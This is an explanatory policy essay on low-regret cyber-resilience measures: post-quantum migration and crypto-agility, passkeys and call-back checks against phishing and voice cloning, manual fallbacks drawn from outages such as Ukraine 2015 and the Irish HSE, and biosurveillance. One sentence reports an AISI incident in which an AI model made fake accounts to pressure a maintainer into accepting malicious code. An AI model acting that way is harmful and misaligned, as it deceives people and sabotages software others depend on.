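Replacing weak cryptography is harder than patching software. Programmers can patch a mistake in how a program implements an encryption method, but if the method itself is weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to a different one. One company can't finish the switch alone, because two computers can use the new method to communicate only if both support it.

Patching also depends on cryptography. Computers confirm that an update came from the software's maker by checking its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. An attacker who could forge signatures could send malicious updates that looked genuine.

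Much of today's cryptography would fail against a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. Governments and companies have begun moving to post-quantum methods, which should resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published the first standards for these methods, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

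AI has begun to find weaknesses in the replacements. HAWK, a lattice-based signature method, was a candidate to become a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). For a key with 128 bits of strength, halving the strength reduces the steps needed to break it from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

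Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so its failure harmed no users. The review process worked as intended, but a company that had built products around HAWK, hoping it would become a standard, would have had to start again.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The most important describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, so making the keys longer adds to an attacker's work much more slowly than designers normally want. Structured lattices follow a repeating pattern, which allows smaller keys but can also help attackers. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

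A panel of cryptographers found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. But the panel expects the attack to improve, and advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Staying with the old methods would be the wrong response. That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, December 2026). Both the old and new methods therefore carry some risk, and outsiders can't yet judge which risk is growing faster.

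### Should planners buy an algorithm or the ability to change it?

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another without rebuilding the system. To achieve it, an organisation lists everywhere it uses cryptography, keeps the choice of method in a few replaceable components instead of scattering it through its programs, makes sure its devices can accept updates, and rehearses the change. This preparation is useful whichever method fails next, and HAWK is a good reason to do it.

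Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $1.5 million on making its systems agile, which cuts the cost of each future change of cryptography from $5 million to $1 million. If it never makes a change, it loses the $1.5 million. One change saves $4 million, so on average the investment pays for itself if the chance of at least one change is above 37.5%. For most companies, one change is close to certain, because NIST proposed in 2024 to stop allowing the main older methods after 2035. A company that has to modify its systems anyway can also make them agile for less if it does both at the same time.

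Agility can also help attackers, who may be able to trick both sides of a connection into using the weakest method they support. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites still accepted deliberately weak encryption left over from US export rules of the 1990s, and that attackers could force visitors' connections to use it. An agile system therefore has to remove old methods as well as add new ones. Some equipment, such as a utility meter with cryptography fixed in hardware, would cost too much to make agile after purchase.

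The more serious objection is that agility can't protect information that an attacker has already copied. A spy can record encrypted messages today and store them until somebody finds a way to read them. Changing the method later protects only later messages. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. An organisation is already too late if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to change methods > years until an attack works.

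Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 20 years and needs five years to change its cryptographic methods. If a working attack will arrive within 25 years, it is already too late. Agility might reduce the five years to one, but 21 years is still a long time to be confident about any method. A shop's login codes expire within minutes, so the time they must stay secret is almost zero and agility provides most of the benefit.

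The hospital can combine an old method with ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both to read the data. This hybrid approach keeps the data protected if a quantum computer breaks the old method first, or if a new attack on lattices breaks ML-KEM first. The common version of ML-KEM adds a little over two kilobytes to the start of each connection, which is a modest amount for ordinary computers but can matter for small battery-powered sensors.

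Cryptographic agility is the low-regret measure for most systems, and it would still be worth having if ML-KEM itself failed. Organisations with secrets that must last for decades should also adopt a hybrid now, because they can't recover what an attacker has already recorded. Committing to any one new algorithm, with the old protection removed and no way to change again, is risky because security then depends on that algorithm alone, and even HAWK looked like a reasonable choice until July.

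## Phishing-resistant login and out-of-band verification

The digital signatures that protect software updates can also protect logins. Most people still log in with a password, often followed by a one-time code. Criminals can get both by phishing, which means tricking people with a fake message or website. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) cites a count of more than 890,000 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2025. AI helps criminals write convincing messages and imitate people the victim trusts.

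Phishing-resistant authentication protects accounts by ensuring that a fake site cannot use any proof of identity it captures at login. Out-of-band verification protects decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice, by confirming the request through a second channel that the requester did not supply.

### How a fake site gets past a one-time code

A one-time code is a short number that a site texts to the user or an app generates about every 30 seconds. It stops a criminal who has only a stolen password, but it fails if the user types it into a fake site that passes it on immediately.

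1. A criminal emails an employee a link to a copy of the company's login page.
2. The employee types in a password, and the fake site forwards it to the real one.
3. The real site accepts the password and texts the employee a code.
4. The employee types the code into the fake site, which forwards that too.
5. The real site logs the criminal in.

The relay takes seconds, so the code is still valid. The real site receives a correct password and a correct code, with no sign that they came through somebody else. Google's *New research* (2019) shows a page that worked this way, checking the victim's password in real time and then asking for the texted code.

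### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a linked pair of keys, a private key that produces signatures and a public key that can only check them. The user's device creates the pair when the user registers with a site, and gives the site only the public key. A security key is a small gadget that does the same job and plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. After registration, each login has five steps.

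1. The site sends the browser a challenge, a long random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the user's device, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The device looks for a private key registered for that address, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address together and sends back the signature.
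5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

The relay fails at the third step. A fake site can fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and pass it to the employee's browser, but the browser reports the fake site's address, and the device has no key for it. Even if the device did sign, the signature would cover the fake site's address and the real site would reject it. The criminal can't correct the address, because any change makes the signature invalid. This protection doesn't depend on the employee spotting the fake page, which may look identical to the real one.

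The private key stored on a security key never leaves it, whereas companies such as Apple and Google copy many phone passkeys in encrypted form between a person's devices. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) compares the two designs. A synced passkey resists fake sites equally well and survives the loss of a phone, but the account that syncs it becomes a valuable target.

Berladskyy and Aßmuth reviewed known attacks on passkeys and added some of their own. They concluded that successful attacks take substantial effort and resources, and that the claim that passkeys resist phishing "largely holds true".

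### What companies have measured

The newest data from large deployments come from *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard. The report combines figures from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal. On average, 93% of their accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of logins used one. Passkey logins succeeded 93% of the time and took 8.5 seconds, compared with 63% and 31.2 seconds for other methods. The FIDO Alliance also reports 81% fewer login problems for help desks.

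The alliance exists to promote passkeys, and people who chose one probably had newer devices and were more confident using them, so passkeys may not explain the whole difference. The figures also measure convenience and don't show how many account takeovers the passkeys prevented.

FIDO Alliance's survey report *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) covered 11,000 consumers and 1,400 people who make decisions about workplace technology. Among organisations that had deployed passkeys, 32% reported fewer phishing incidents. The figure may be this low because many of them still accept passwords. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe an attack on the passkey itself as hard, but a fake site can still capture the password if the account has one. Arslan (2026), in *Passkey Attacks*, reports that 68% of organisations are deploying passkeys and 28% have dropped passwords completely. Even at Google, passkeys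 account for fewer than three in ten logins, according to Dashlane (2026), which sells a password manager.

The best direct evidence of protection dates from 2019, when Google and researchers from two American universities published a year-long study of 350,000 hijacking attempts on 1.2 million users (TechSpot, *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*). Texted codes blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Prompts on the user's phone blocked 99% and 90%, respectively. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. Those users were probably more careful in other ways too, and Google's summary does not give their number, but the result is what one would expect from the design of the login.

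The targeted attacks in Google's study were by hackers for hire, who charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for a month or more. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced this level of risk. AI could make such persistence cheap enough to use against ordinary employees, and texted codes performed worst against targeted attacks. Account takeover is already becoming more lucrative in the UK, where criminals' revenue from it rose 417% in a year, according to *Police Urge Passkey Use After Surge in Cybercrime Profits* (Muncaster, 2026).

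### Cloned voices and faces

Criminals can steal money without breaking into an account if they persuade its owner to send it. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all AI-generated fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

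The employee was right to doubt the message and look for more evidence, but the evidence came from a call the criminals had set up.

Arup was a victim of business email compromise, a type of fraud in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, recorded $3 billion in losses from this fraud in 2025. Victims mentioned AI in cases worth about $30 million of that total, according to PPC Land. Across all types of internet crime, the cases in which victims mentioned AI were worth $893 million. True AI-related losses are probably higher, because the FBI counted a case as AI-related only if the victim said so, and many victims can't tell whether AI was used.

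In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether both came from the same person. They answered "same" 69% of the time for two real recordings of one person, 59% for a real recording and a clone, and 26% for real recordings of two different people. Listeners therefore accepted a clone almost as often as a second real recording of the speaker. They could not identify the speaker in 78% of the trials, and people are better at matching voices they know, so an employee might do better with a close colleague than with a director they hear twice a year.

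For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) asked 1,768 people to judge whether voice clips were real or fake, using fakes from 138 systems. The participants recognised 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the real voices. In a similar test in 2021, people had recognised about 73% of each. People had become more suspicious of real voices without getting better at spotting fakes. The participants were volunteers playing an online game who could replay each clip as often as they liked, which an employee on a live call cannot do. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that used scam scripts read by people and by generic AI voices. Its 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, though 22 people are too few to give a reliable figure.

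If a company's staff received 10,000 calls a year asking for something sensitive, and ten of them used cloned voices, then at the rates Müller and Choong found, the staff would catch about seven of the fakes and wrongly doubt about 3,600 genuine callers. A computer detector in the same study was right 94.5% of the time. If it did equally well on real and fake voices, it would still raise about 550 false alarms. Such detectors also often do worse on voice systems they weren't trained on.

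### Confirming a request without judging the voice

With out-of-band verification, an employee doesn't have to judge whether a voice is real. Suppose a finance director appears on a video call and asks an employee to send $2 million to a new supplier. A careful company would combine four checks.

- **Call back on a number already held.** The employee ends the call and rings the director on a number from the company's records, never one from the message or the call itself.
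- **Require two approvers.** A second person makes a separate check before releasing the money. A colleague who only joins the same fake call adds nothing.
- **Agree a code phrase.** The director and the finance staff choose one in person beforehand, and the caller has to supply it. They should change it after each use, because anyone who hears it could use it again.
- **Delay large transfers.** The company waits a day before sending an unusually large payment and notifies the director in the meantime.

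Cloning the director's voice doesn't let a criminal intercept calls to the director's phone, so calling back on the director's usual number works equally well against a crude fake and a perfect one. To defeat the call-back, the criminal would also have to take over that number, perhaps by deceiving the mobile operator, or change it in the company's records. Either step takes more work and creates another chance to catch the fraud. At Arup, a call to the chief financial officer's usual number before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud.

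The delay is useful because stolen money is hard to recover. In 2025, an FBI team froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion in thefts it tried to stop, according to the news site Security Point Break (2026). A company that hasn't yet sent the money can cancel the payment. There are few published measurements of how much call-backs reduce fraud, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work.

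### Ways round both measures

People lose phones and security keys, so most sites offer another way in, such as an emailed link or a texted code. A criminal can claim to have lost the passkey and attack that route instead. A company that introduces passkeys but still resets accounts by text message has strengthened its normal login but left account recovery as vulnerable as before.

Phishing-resistant login also depends on help desks checking requests properly, because an attacker who deceives the help desk may be able to get a new key registered. In 2023, criminals reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. The company estimated that the attack cost it about $100 million. A help desk can guard against such calls with out-of-band verification, for instance by calling the employee's manager on a known number before it registers a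 new key.

An attacker can also wait until the user has logged in. The site then gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from page to page. Malicious software on the user's computer can copy the cookie, and the attacker can use it to get into the account without the passkey. Sites can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner, tying them to one device, or asking for the passkey again before a sensitive action.

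Confirming someone's identity doesn't help when that person has been deceived. White (2026) points out in *Authentication does not equal authorization* that a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended. If a criminal has convinced the real finance director that a worthless company is a bargain, the director will log in with a genuine passkey and sincerely confirm the payment when the employee calls back. IC3 recorded $8.6 billion in losses from investment fraud in 2025, almost three times the figure for business email compromise, and victims of investment fraud typically send the money themselves. Of the four checks, a delay probably helps them most, because it gives them time to think or talk to somebody else.

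A passkey also doesn't prove legal identity. It proves that the person logging in controls the key registered earlier, but not that person's name or that two accounts belong to different people. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 AISI test in which an AI model made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, but passkeys would not have exposed the accounts, since each could have had its own.

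Somebody has to check documents or official records to establish legal identity when an account opens, and AI can help criminals forge those too. Banks need that check, but most websites only need to know that a returning visitor is the same person as before. Identity systems that record more than this can also help governments monitor populations.

### What the measures cost

Stricter logins lock out some legitimate users. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when prompted to use it, and 34% couldn't remember their second email address. A company can reduce this problem by giving each employee two security keys and telling them to keep one somewhere safe.

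Suppose a company buys two $30 keys for each of its 10,000 employees, for a total of $600,000. If each employee logs in once per working day and saves the 22.7 seconds per login found in the FIDO data, the company saves about 13,900 hours a year. At $50 an hour, those hours are worth about $690,000, so the keys could pay for themselves within a year even if they never stopped an attack. The saving would be much smaller in a company whose employees stay logged in for weeks, and the company also has to pay people to set up the keys and replace lost ones.

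Public services have a harder problem because they can't give everyone two keys. According to *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026), the UK government is introducing passkeys for GOV.UK One Login, which has more than 23 million users. If 7% of them could not use a passkey, as in the FIDO data, about 1.6 million people would need another way to log in. Many would probably have old phones or rely on shared computers. Keeping a second login method gives criminals another route to try, but removing it could cut these people off from services they need.

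Synced passkeys also make users dependent on the company that stores them. If Google or Apple locks someone's account by mistake, that person could lose access to many unrelated services. Registering a security key, or a second passkey stored with a different company, reduces this risk, but few people are likely to do so unless a site prompts them.

The main expense of out-of-band verification is staff time. Suppose a call-back takes two people ten minutes each, which costs about $17 at $50 an hour. If one payment request in 10,000 is fraudulent and call-backs stop 80% of the frauds, a call-back is worth making for payments above about $210,000. If AI makes fraudulent requests ten times as common, the threshold falls to $21,000. A company can count the attempts it receives and lower the threshold as they rise, without having to predict the increase.

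Checks can also slow decisions in an emergency. A power company under attack at 3 a.m. might need to disconnect a supplier before anyone can reach the director. Exempting urgent requests would ruin the procedure, since criminals nearly always say their request is urgent. The company could instead name deputies in advance, keep their numbers on paper, and let staff take reversible steps without a check. Staff could then disconnect the supplier immediately but would have to confirm any request to reconnect it.

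### Do they pass the test?

Phishing-resistant login is close to strictly no-regret for an organisation's staff, because the time it saves compared with passwords and one-time codes can cover its cost even in a future without phishing. This depends on providing spare keys, replacing lost ones securely, and switching off passwords once the keys work. Administrators should get it first, because intruders who steal their credentials can delete backups. Making passkeys compulsory for everyone who uses a public service isn't no-regret, since people without suitable devices would be worse off in every future.

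Out-of-band verification is low-regret for large payments, changes to a supplier's bank details and requests to reset a login. The company loses only some staff time if fraud turns out to be rarer than expected, and the check still works even if voice cloning becomes perfect. Applying it to every small request would cost more than it saved, and busy staff would soon start approving requests without making the verification call.

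## Manual fallbacks for essential services

Backups, patches and secure logins help keep computers working, while a manual fallback lets people run an essential service by hand when computers stop. The fallback depends on staff who can do a job they rarely do, so an organisation has to keep paying for it, and the cost usually rises as the organisation automates.

### What a fallback needs

Staff need five things to run a service by hand, and all five deteriorate if nobody looks after them.

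- Equipment that works without the network, such as a switch that a person can turn at an electricity substation. Companies lose it when they replace old machines with models that accept only digital commands.
- Printed data, such as patients' medicines, wiring diagrams and phone numbers. A list of a hospital's patients goes out of date within hours.
- Practice in the manual procedure. Experienced staff retire, and reliance on AI may leave their successors with less skill.
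- Authority to switch to manual work. If only one director can give the order and that director is on a plane, staff may wait for hours.
- A way back to the computers, including time to type up paper records and check that the restored machines are safe. Old paper forms may not match a new computer system.

### Four outages

| Case | What people did by hand | Service during the outage | How long it lasted |
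|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Closed circuit breakers at substations | No power until crews arrived | 3–6 hours |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Ran metal plants | Near normal in most divisions, 70–80% in the main extrusion units after a week | About three months |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Kept patient records on paper | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services | 130 days |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Replaced some electronic billing and insurance approvals | Most hospitals found their workarounds only somewhat successful | Weeks or longer |

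On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and used the companies' control software to switch off substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers also wiped control computers, permanently disabled devices that linked substations to the control room, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report the outage.

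Field staff went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that power was back everywhere within three to six hours. The companies were still running their networks under constraints two months later, because the attackers had destroyed equipment needed for remote control.

The fallback worked partly because the grid was old-fashioned. E&E News credits Soviet-era manual controls, and IEEE Spectrum's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* credits the grid's limited automation. SANS warned that more automated companies might be unable to restore large areas manually. Larger grids also take longer to restore by hand. If 20 crews each need two hours to reach and restart a substation, they can restart 60 substations in six hours, but they would need two and a half days to restart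 600.

A cyberattack on 19 March 2019 affected the whole of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Most of its divisions kept production close to normal through "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures" (Norsk Hydro, *Cyber-attack on Hydro*). But in the division that presses aluminium into shaped parts, three units were running at 70-80% of capacity a week after the attack, and a fourth, which makes building systems, was almost at a standstill (AlCircle, *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*). Making many different parts to order probably requires more information from computers than running a smelter does.

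Norsk Hydro estimated the first week's losses at NOK 300–350 million, mostly from lost sales in that division. It estimated losses of NOK 550–650 million for the first half of the year, so roughly half came in the first week. Operations had largely returned to normal by the end of June.

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, shut down its entire network on 14 May 2021 to stop ransomware from spreading. Staff switched to paper. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) describes slower blood tests, delayed admissions and discharges, and difficulty handing patients over between staff. Five centres stopped radiotherapy for several days, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. According to The Stack, 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

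A week after the attack, the criminals released a decryption tool, although the HSE says it paid no ransom. Even with the tool, the HSE took until September to restore 99% of its applications. It had backups, but it judged that restoring so many systems, mainly from disks and tapes, would take much longer than decrypting them. The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, not counting the staff time spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards, which it could not calculate.

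Change Healthcare, a US company, passes bills and requests for approval between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handled 15 billion transactions a year when it was hit by a cyberattack in February 2024, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Hospitals Report Significant Disruptions in Service Due to Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024). Hospitals could still treat patients, but many could not get paid or get insurers to approve treatment. In a survey reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*, 67% of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another such company, 81% found their workarounds only somewhat successful, and 11% found them unsuccessful.

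A manual fallback for a shared network has to work for the organizations at both ends. A hospital that fills in claims on paper needs an insurer with staff ready to read them, whereas a Ukrainian engineer could close a breaker alone. In September 2025, ransomware disabled shared check-in software from Collins Aerospace at several European airports. Staff in Brussels checked passengers in by hand, but the airport still asked airlines to cancel about half of the following Monday's departures.

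### Why the backlog outlasts the outage

Work that people cannot do during an outage often waits for them afterwards. The time needed to clear it is

days of outage × share of work left undone ÷ spare capacity afterwards.

Suppose a hospital laboratory loses its computers for ten days and works at 30% of its normal capacity. It leaves 70% of each day's work undone, so it has a backlog of seven days' work when the computers are restored. New samples keep arriving at the usual rate. If the laboratory can then work 10% faster than normal, it clears a tenth of a day's work from the backlog each day and needs 70 days to catch up.

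A fallback that ran at 60% of capacity would leave a backlog of four days' work and cut the recovery from 70 days to 40. Hiring enough temporary staff to work 20% faster would instead cut it to 35 days. A laboratory with no spare capacity would never catch up.

Work done on paper also adds to the backlog, because staff have to type up the results later. In the original example, the laboratory did three days' worth of work by hand. If typing it up takes a quarter as long as the work itself, that adds three-quarters of a day, and the recovery takes about 78 days. A long outage can leave a large backlog even if it is mild. A laboratory running at 90% capacity for 130 days, the length of the Irish restoration, would accumulate 13 days of work and need another 130 days to clear it.

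The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* reports that 60% of the hospitals the association surveyed said they needed between two weeks and three months to return to normal once Change was fully working again.

The formula does not apply to work that cannot wait. A hospital cannot make up for a missed emergency scan two months later, and even a short break in treatment may harm a cancer patient. There is little evidence of how much the outages harmed patients. Irish auditors found that Covid-19 had also lengthened waiting lists and that its effect was difficult to separate from that of the outage. In the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% said the Change attack had directly affected patient care, and nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting care because of delays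 in insurers' approvals. The survey did not measure deaths or injuries, and the association represents hospitals that wanted financial help.

Working on paper can also cause harm after the outage ends. Irish staff lacked the automatic prompts that normally remind them to record everything, so some information may never have reached patients' files. The HSE could not recover some of its data, and expected the gaps to affect treatment for some time. If a hospital writes 5,000 medicine orders a day and makes one extra mistake in every 500 when it works on paper, it will make 100 extra mistakes in ten days, some of which could be dangerous.

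### Why manual capacity gets dearer

The Ukrainian companies' fallback cost them very little because they already employed people to visit substations. Automation removes this advantage. Suppose an electricity company needs 40 people who can operate its substations by hand. (The figures for this company and for the hospital below are illustrative.) If it already employs 40 field staff for ordinary work, they only need some practice. If automation cuts the ordinary work to ten jobs, keeping the other 30 people costs $3 million a year at $100,000 each.

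The company could instead train 30 of its office engineers. Ten days of practice a year for each engineer, at $400 a day, would cost $120,000 a year, far less than keeping 30 extra field staff. The engineers would be slower, though, and their normal work would stop during an emergency, when the company might need it most.

Manual fallbacks also require spending on equipment. Keeping a working mechanical switch takes some maintenance, but putting one back after a refit means buying and installing a second control system. Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* describes a US electricity industry programme for running the grid without digital systems, which includes preserving the handles that let workers open and close circuits at a substation. These handles would also be useful if an attacker fed operators false readings, because a worker at the substation can see whether a switch is open.

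The company also gives up some efficiency if it keeps a process simple enough to run by hand. A hospital might use software to reassign beds and operating theatres every few minutes, which no one could do on paper. Forbidding the software would sacrifice its benefits every day. It is usually better to use the software and keep a cruder plan for emergencies, but staff then have to practise a second way of working.

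Managers who need to save money have good reasons to cut manual fallbacks first. Cancelling a drill frees staff immediately, and nobody notices the loss until the next outage, by which time the manager may have left. Much of the harm from that outage will also fall on customers and patients rather than on the organisation.

Some security specialists think manual controls are the wrong thing to buy. Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security company, told E&E News in 2016 that pursuing them at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward", and that companies should concentrate on better patches and safer software. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US electricity companies, replied in effect that no protection works every time. Thomas's objection is strong when a company would have to install manual controls with money meant for patching, but much weaker when the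 company already has the controls and only needs to keep them.

### Minimum service levels

An organisation can limit its manual fallbacks to a few functions that people cannot go without and decide how much of each to maintain by hand.

Suppose a complete stoppage at a hospital would do $10 million of harm a day. Emergency care, intensive care, medicines and urgent blood tests make up a fifth of the hospital's work, but losing them would cause $8 million of that harm. Preparing to do all the work on paper would cost $8 million a year, and preparing to do only the essential fifth would cost $1 million. The hospital expects a ten-day outage once every 20 years, an average of half a day a year.

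| Fallback | Yearly cost | Harm avoided per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | $8 million | $5 million | −$3 million |
| Essential fifth | $1 million | $4 million | +$3 million |

The hospital should cover only the essential fifth, because each year the rest would cost another $7 million and avoid only $1 million of harm. Covering the essential functions would be worthwhile even if ten-day outages came only once every 80 years, while covering the rest would require one about every three years. The table's figures are for a fallback that works perfectly, but covering the essential functions would still be worth the cost if it prevented only half the harm.

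Government advice is moving towards this approach. In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) asked operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA started a programme with the same name in May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* explains that operators should identify their critical customers, set a level of service for them and work out which equipment they need to provide it. They should assume that phone lines, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to their control systems. In July, CISA (2026) and the Australian centre published joint advice on isolating vital systems.

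Isolation is less drastic than manual operation because the local computers keep working. CISA wants operators to practise manual operation in case isolation fails, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company that has rehearsed both isolation and manual operation can tolerate shutting down its own infrastructure if it has to. But CISA's programme is not binding regulation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, so companies can still save money by ignoring it.

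E-ISAC and SANS suggested that electricity companies could borrow spare parts and assistance from one another. But as with restoring backups, outside help may be scarce if AI-enabled attacks hit many places at once, a danger that Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) also raises. A town is better placed if its water company can deliver 30% of its normal supply with its own staff than if the company could deliver 80% with engineers borrowed from a neighbour that is also under attack.

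### Cash and offline cards in Sweden

Sweden has applied the idea of a minimum service to payments. Swedes use cash for only about one in ten shop purchases, down from one in four in 2010, so many people could be unable to buy food if the card networks failed.

Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies in Sweden have had to accept cash at staffed tills. The law, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), limits the duty to purchases of up to a tenth of an official index amount (about SEK 5,900 in 2026) and to 25 coins. A shop is exempt if it cannot keep the premises secure or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close. Any shop can also refuse cash for a particular sale if it has an acceptable reason.

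According to the government's bill, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), no authority checks whether shops comply with the duty to accept cash, and the law does not give individual customers the right to pay in cash. The government expected no extra costs for shops because a trade survey had found that 97% of grocers already took cash. Sweden's financial regulator and several other bodies called the government's cost analysis inadequate. Cash also increases the risk of robbery and makes money laundering easier.

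Cash works as a fallback only if people can get it, spend it and return it to a bank. The number of bank counters where businesses could deposit cash fell by about 85% between 2017 and 2024, and a single company, Loomis, supplies nearly all the small notes and coins that shops need for change. An attack on Loomis could therefore weaken the fallback. A second law requires the largest banks to provide deposit points for consumers and suitable cash services for businesses, but the banks' association said they could not fully comply until 2027.

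Sweden added a second fallback on the same day through an agreement between its central bank (the Riksbank), banks, card companies and retailers. It lets people buy essential goods by card when data connections are down for up to seven days. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains how it works.

1. The customer inserts a physical card into the terminal and enters the PIN.
2. The chip on the card approves the purchase, up to a set amount, without contacting the bank.
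3. The terminal stores the payment.
4. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the payment on, and the bank takes the money from the customer's account.

Someone has to bear the loss if a customer makes an offline card payment and the account turns out to be empty, which is one reason to limit the amount. The terminal also needs electricity, and customers who pay only by phone cannot use the system. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) announced a study of whether Swish, Sweden's main mobile payment service, could work offline.

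The Riksbank asks households to keep several means of payment. Its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) suggests about SEK 1,000 in cash per adult, in mixed denominations. At 2% interest, a person holding that much cash would lose SEK 20 a year in interest. Encouraging people to spend cash occasionally would also keep shops in practice at accepting it, so that they could do so in an emergency.

### Which functions to keep by hand

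A fallback is low-regret when it covers a function that people cannot postpone, uses equipment and staff the organisation already has, and is practised regularly. Closing breakers by hand meets these conditions wherever the manual switches are still in place. Paper procedures for a hospital's emergency care, medicines and urgent tests also meet them, as does a small reserve of cash at home. None of these is strictly no-regret, because the money spent on them brings no return if no serious outages occur.

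For most organisations, keeping a complete manual copy of a large automated service is not a low-regret measure, and neither is replacing a network like Change Healthcare's with paper. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Testimony for Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing on Cybersecurity* (2024) says that the hospitals' manual substitutes were often ineffective, added considerable cost and took staff away from other tasks. A hospital would do better to keep a tested connection to a second claims processor, provided that it could handle everyone who would switch to it at once.

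Planners who call a fallback low-regret should state its yearly cost and the number of people who must stay in practice. The hospital's fallback costs $1 million a year, and that will rise as fewer staff remember working on paper. If the hospital stops the drills after three years to save money, few people will know how to use the paper forms it has stored.

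## Biosurveillance and early warning of outbreaks

An epidemic can spread for weeks before anyone notices. Biosurveillance is the routine monitoring of people, wastewater, air or animals for signs of outbreaks. It appeals to people who worry about AI-assisted bioterrorism because a laboratory that looks for flu and measles every week might also notice an engineered virus. But an early warning prevents illness only if health officials act on it.

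### Three ways to notice an outbreak

In case reporting, a sick person sees a doctor, the doctor orders a test, and the laboratory tells the health department if it finds a disease on the official list. Doctors can also report illnesses they can't explain, as some in Wuhan did with Covid-19 in December 2019. Case reporting can therefore reveal an unknown disease, but only after it has made people ill enough to seek care. If 12 days pass between an infection and the report, and infections double every week, the outbreak more than triples in that time.

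Wastewater testing can detect a virus even if nobody sees a doctor, because infected people often shed its genetic material into the sewers. Laboratories usually look for this material with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure. PCR is quick, cheap and sensitive, but it detects only stretches chosen in advance. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes the network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2024 the network had more than 1,800 sites serving about 45% of the population, and it accepted results for 31 targets. It has gaps in rural areas and can't cover homes without sewers. But laboratories can add a known target quickly. The number of sites testing for H5 bird flu rose from 25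 in 2023 to 551 in 2024, after the virus spread among dairy cattle.

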